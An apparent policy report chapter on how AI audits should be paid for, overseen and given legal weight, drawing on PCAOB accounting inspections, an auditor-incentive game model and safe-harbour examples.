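### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor who wants to be rehired may avoid writing a report that causes trouble, whatever the law says about sending it to enforcers. The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence for not letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Raji and colleagues found the same problem in other settings. Car owners who could choose their inspector picked lenient ones. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

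Selling other services to the same client can make an auditor even more lenient. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell to drivers were more likely to pass cars that should have failed, though one study of expert reports on company takeovers found no such harm. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) divides AI auditors into established auditors, new entrants and publicly accredited gatekeepers. A ban on selling other services to audit clients would probably affect the established auditors most, since they have the most to sell.

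The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal intermediary between developers and auditors that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to support the auditors, including new ones. An auditor would then have little reason to please any particular developer.

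The plan would also address a shortage of money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the current funding of assessors brittle, because many are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess. But a voluntary fee would also be unreliable, because a developer that expects a bad audit has good reason not to take part, and any developer that leaves stops paying. A compulsory fee would solve both problems, though it would require a law that developers might fight.

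Neutral assignment can also send an auditor that knows too little about the company. Raji and colleagues note that researchers in several fields have found that an auditor's independence conflicts with its knowledge of a particular company. Assignments of two or three years would ease this conflict, but there are so few evaluators that the clearinghouse would sometimes have no real choice of whom to assign.

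### How the accounting watchdog works

Despite this evidence, American companies still choose and pay their own accountants. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation, to check the accountants' work. The PCAOB is the usual model for an "auditor of auditors" in AI. NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, lists similar boards among the ideas it drew from public comments.

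The PCAOB registers accounting firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms that break the rules, as the SEC (2026) explains. The other powers have force because a firm must be registered to audit a listed American company. Penalties range from fines to a ban from the industry.

The PCAOB inspects accounting firms with roughly 100 or more listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) reports that at each of the largest firms, inspectors selected about 50 of some 1,000 audits a year, favouring those where errors were more likely, then read the files and interviewed the audit team. If an audit lacked enough evidence for its conclusion, the PCAOB published a "Part I" finding that named the accounting firm but not the client. Problems with the whole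 firm, such as a culture that puts profit ahead of quality, went into "Part II", which stays secret if the firm fixes them within a year.

The SEC supervises the PCAOB closely, appointing the board's members and approving its budget every year. The SEC (2026) approved $362.1 million for 2026, about 9% less than the year before. Most of the money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so companies pay for the inspections but can't choose the inspectors. An accounting firm sees a draft of its inspection report and has 30 days to dispute it with the board. After the board approves the final version, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC to review the findings.

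### Did the inspections improve audits?

On the whole, inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, improved auditors' work, though passing an inspection seems to make some auditors relax. Daniel Aobdia studied the PCAOB's confidential records for 2003 to 2013 while he worked there. After inspectors found a serious deficiency in an audit (a "Part I finding"), accountants spent 9% more hours on the same client the next year than on comparable uninspected audits, and partners, the most senior staff, spent 20% more. Two years later, fewer of these clients had to correct their published accounts. Work also increased on other audits led by the same partner or office.

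But 72% of inspected audits passed, and for these, quality fell the next year and hours fell the year after. Accountants may have reasoned that the PCAOB was less likely to return, or that they had been doing more than it required. Firms that specialised in their client's industry didn't reduce their effort. Aobdia told Kellogg Insight that the overall effect was probably still positive and suggested random inspections, so that nobody could feel safe after passing. An AI board would need random inspections even more, because in a small field it is easier to guess who will be inspected next.

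Investors also seem to have trusted company accounts more. The new regime reached different companies at different times, and *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used this to study its effect. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once the regime applied to it, as they would if they found the figures more believable. This measures trust rather than accuracy, for which a study cited by Raji and colleagues gives better evidence. It found that accountants the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than those it could not, who were mostly abroad. Another study found that inspections drove some of the worse accountants out of the market.

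Comparisons between countries are harder to learn from. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that countries with stronger institutions set up such boards sooner, and those countries might have had better audits even without the boards.

Audit inspectors think that publicity and punishment affect how accountants work. In *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, Hanlon and Shroff (2022) surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries, 27% of the inspection staff. A large majority said that accountants often changed their procedures in response to feedback. The inspectors thought accountants did so to avoid public criticism and enforcement, though some believed that accountants cared more about keeping fees low than about raising quality. Inspectors have a reason to think well of inspection, so the survey is better evidence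 of accountants' motives than of whether inspection works.

### A watchdog under pressure

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and required staff cuts, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

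The same article raises doubts about the inspections themselves. At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 share would have been 14% to 17%. At Ernst & Young, the share fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over the same three years. The article describes chance as a very unlikely explanation and suggests that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, though it calls this speculative. The firms may instead have improved. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections confidential.

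The PCAOB may soon loosen its rules. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to revamp the inspection programme (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). The board has asked for comments on focusing more on firms' quality control (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities*, 2026). Yet it has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate that quality control (Corso, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, 2026). In August, the board was preparing to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

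Enforcement may move from the PCAOB to the SEC, which is hiring for a new group to pursue misconduct by auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) points out that the PCAOB must keep its cases secret until it settles or decides them, so accounting firms can put off bad publicity for years by dragging out the process. Moving enforcement to the SEC could fix this.

An AI oversight board with the same structure would have the same weakness, because whoever appoints its members and approves its budget could make it lenient without changing the law. The clearinghouse proposal cites recent Supreme Court decisions that have reduced the independence of federal agencies as a reason to rely on private auditors. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, so a president who wanted lenient auditors could try to get them by controlling who assigns the work. Congress could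 make this harder by setting the fee in law and requiring the board to publish how many findings it dropped after a developer or auditor objected, and why. Those disclosures would at least let outsiders distinguish better audits from softer inspections.

### A board for AI auditors

Raji and colleagues proposed an oversight board for AI audits in 2022, when most of the debate concerned biased algorithms in hiring, housing and policing. The board would set standards and the expected scope of audits, discipline auditors who broke the rules, and decide whether companies had to change auditors periodically. It could also vet auditors before they received confidential access. A developer could protect its secrets by letting auditors test its system through a controlled interface without seeing its inner workings. The US government already tests facial recognition software through a special interface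 that protects companies' models.

They preferred accreditation by a professional body to government licences. Licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work, and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. For example, several studies found that stricter rules for accountants had no meaningful effect on quality. They also wanted journalists, law firms and public interest groups to be eligible, since academics and large consultancies may overlook the people an AI system harms.

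A public registry of audit results would connect this board to enforcers, who would learn of the results directly. Every audit would produce a report, and the registry would contain at least a summary, so a company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to hide a bad result. A national system for reporting incidents would help regulators decide what to audit next. Raji and colleagues note that complaints about care homes have predicted how well the homes do at their next inspection. But people differ in how readily they complain, so a regulator that relies on complaints may neglect those who stay silent.

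Raji and colleagues saw merit in the PCAOB's practice of not publishing problems that a firm fixes within a year. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, and in AI it would reduce the loss of candour that comes from tying audits to enforcement. A year is too long for AI, because a developer may have replaced the model by then. Thirty days would be more sensible for most faults. The enforcer should see serious faults at once, even if the public doesn't.

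They also admitted that their evidence treats each rule separately, although the rules may depend on one another. Deep access, for example, is of little use if the auditor is afraid to report what it finds. A legislature that adopted only the cheapest parts of their plan might therefore gain very little.

### Paying auditors to prevent violations

If a government pays auditors for each violation they catch, it can fail to reward careful work, as Bova et al. (2024) show in *Both eyes open*. In their model, AI companies can see whether their auditor is careful, and many learn to behave safely only if it is. A careful auditor earns 1 less than its costs, while a careless one catches nothing and breaks even.

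If auditors earn a bounty for catching violations, a careful auditor deters its clients from cheating, so it has nothing to catch and collects no reward. A careless auditor also catches nothing but has lower costs. Auditors therefore stop working carefully, and the companies go back to cheating. Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and withdrawing the payment if the auditor misses a violation. With a payment of 1.2, auditors whose clients behave this way earn the following.

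| How government pays | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each violation caught | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2, withdrawn after a missed violation | 0.2 | 0 |

The earlier inspection game had the same problem, because the enforcer had less incentive to inspect once violations became rare. Here the auditor is also paid for deterring violations. Bova et al. also found that adding a bounty to the better scheme only weakened it.

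A payment of this size doesn't attract careful auditors if companies cheat no matter who audits them. A larger payment would, but it could also lead auditors to slow down companies that pose little danger. The scheme's benefits were also weaker with 10 AI companies than with 50, and fewer than 10 companies are at the frontier.

Most importantly, the government has to find out what auditors missed. In the simple version above, it always does. If it discovers a missed violation only some of the time, a careless auditor usually keeps the money. With a payment of 1.2 times the extra cost of being careful, careful work pays better only if the government discovers more than 83% of misses. If it discovers 20%, the payment would have to exceed five times that cost.

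### Back-checks and penalties

A penalty for negligent auditors can make up for infrequent checks. Suppose a careful audit costs $1 million more than a careless one, and the government pays $1.2 million per audit and discovers 20% of the problems auditors miss. A fine of just over $3.8 million, on top of the lost payment, then makes careful work the better choice. Many evaluators are small nonprofits that couldn't pay such a fine, so suspension would often be the more realistic threat. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw the accreditation of a food auditor that approves a supplier later linked to an outbreak, or that refuses to show the agency its records.

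Regulators shouldn't wait for a disaster to expose careless AI audits, because the worst AI failures are rare and could be catastrophic. Having a second team back-check a random sample of audits can expose careless work earlier, and the PCAOB's record suggests that such checks change auditors' behaviour. The second team must be competent and have no hope of working with the first. It also needs good files, which Illinois doesn't require auditors to keep. A back-check costs money even when the original audit was sound.

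The penalty for missing a false claim should depend on whether the auditor did reasonable work, since careful auditors miss things too. The good auditors in the targeting example failed to flag two false claims out of ten. If the law punished every miss, they would protect themselves by flagging far more true claims or refusing risky clients. Aobdia found that large accounting firms became more likely to drop difficult clients after an inspector criticised their work. Dropping clients could be useful if the law requires an audit, because a developer that obstructs its auditor might then struggle to find another.

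### A guaranteed minimum of public testing

A law could require a public body to test every frontier developer at least once a year, whatever private auditors report. The body would then keep its skills even in quiet years and have its own results to compare with the auditors'.

The cost is manageable. Stein and colleagues estimated that demanding tests take 10 to 100 person-months each. If every test took that long, testing six developers once a year would require 5 to 50 full-time staff. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1 million to $10 million a year, before computing costs. The upper figure equals the whole budget of the American testing center. According to the Associated Press, the center had no permanent leader in November 2026. Congress had started asking in August why the center no longer published its reports. A testing minimum that an administration can meet in secret would do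 little to reassure anybody, so the law should also require some form of publication.

Public testers also miss problems. For years, the government's tests of facial recognition didn't measure differences between racial groups. Outside researchers published an audit of those differences first, and the government's tests later showed that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. A guaranteed minimum should therefore let outsiders suggest what the public body tests.

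### What should a passed audit be worth in court?

Some bills offer developers a safe harbour, meaning legal protection in return for passing an audit. The strongest version gives full immunity. A weaker one creates a rebuttable presumption, under which the other side must show that the developer was careless. The weakest lets a court consider the audit as evidence of care. Connecticut's pilot is in between, since certification helps a company in court but doesn't protect it completely.

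The effect on developers is easiest to see when an auditor makes a mistake. Suppose that leaving out a $40 million precaution creates a 10% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage, and that the auditor misses the omission. Without an audit, injured people would have a 60% chance of proving carelessness after an accident, so the developer's expected damages would be $60 million and the precaution would be worth buying. The 60% figure and the other chances in the table are invented.

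| Legal effect of a passed audit | Chance that the victims win | Expected damages | Does the developer buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | 50% | $50 million | Yes |
| Rebuttable presumption | 30% | $30 million | No |
| Full immunity | 0% | $0 | No |

A perfect auditor would have refused to pass the developer, so even immunity would have done no harm. Stronger legal protection requires a better auditor. It also makes a pass more valuable to a developer that skips the precaution. A pass saves that developer $10 million in expected damages if the audit is only evidence of care, and $60 million if it gives immunity. Immunity would therefore persuade more developers to join a voluntary scheme, but it would also give them more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

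If passing an audit gave a developer immunity from public penalties, the enforcer would also have little reason to gather evidence against audited developers, because it couldn't act on it. Audits would then displace enforcement almost completely, even when the auditor was wrong. If the immunity covered only private lawsuits, the enforcer could still act, but it would lose the evidence that those lawsuits bring to light.

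If an audit creates a presumption that the developer took care, the enforcer still has a case when it can show that the audit missed something. The enforcer therefore has a reason to read the auditor's files, which is a useful check on the auditor. Having to rebut the presumption also makes cases more expensive, so a busy enforcer may concentrate on developers without audits. The enforcer's job changes least if the audit is only evidence of care. A thorough audit will still help a careful developer, because a judge can see what the auditor did.

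Where the law requires an audit, as in Illinois, developers don't need a reward for having one, so there is little reason to treat the audit as more than evidence of care. A voluntary scheme may need to offer a presumption of care to attract any developers. That presumption should cover only the risks and model version the auditor examined, and a developer that misled its auditor should lose it.
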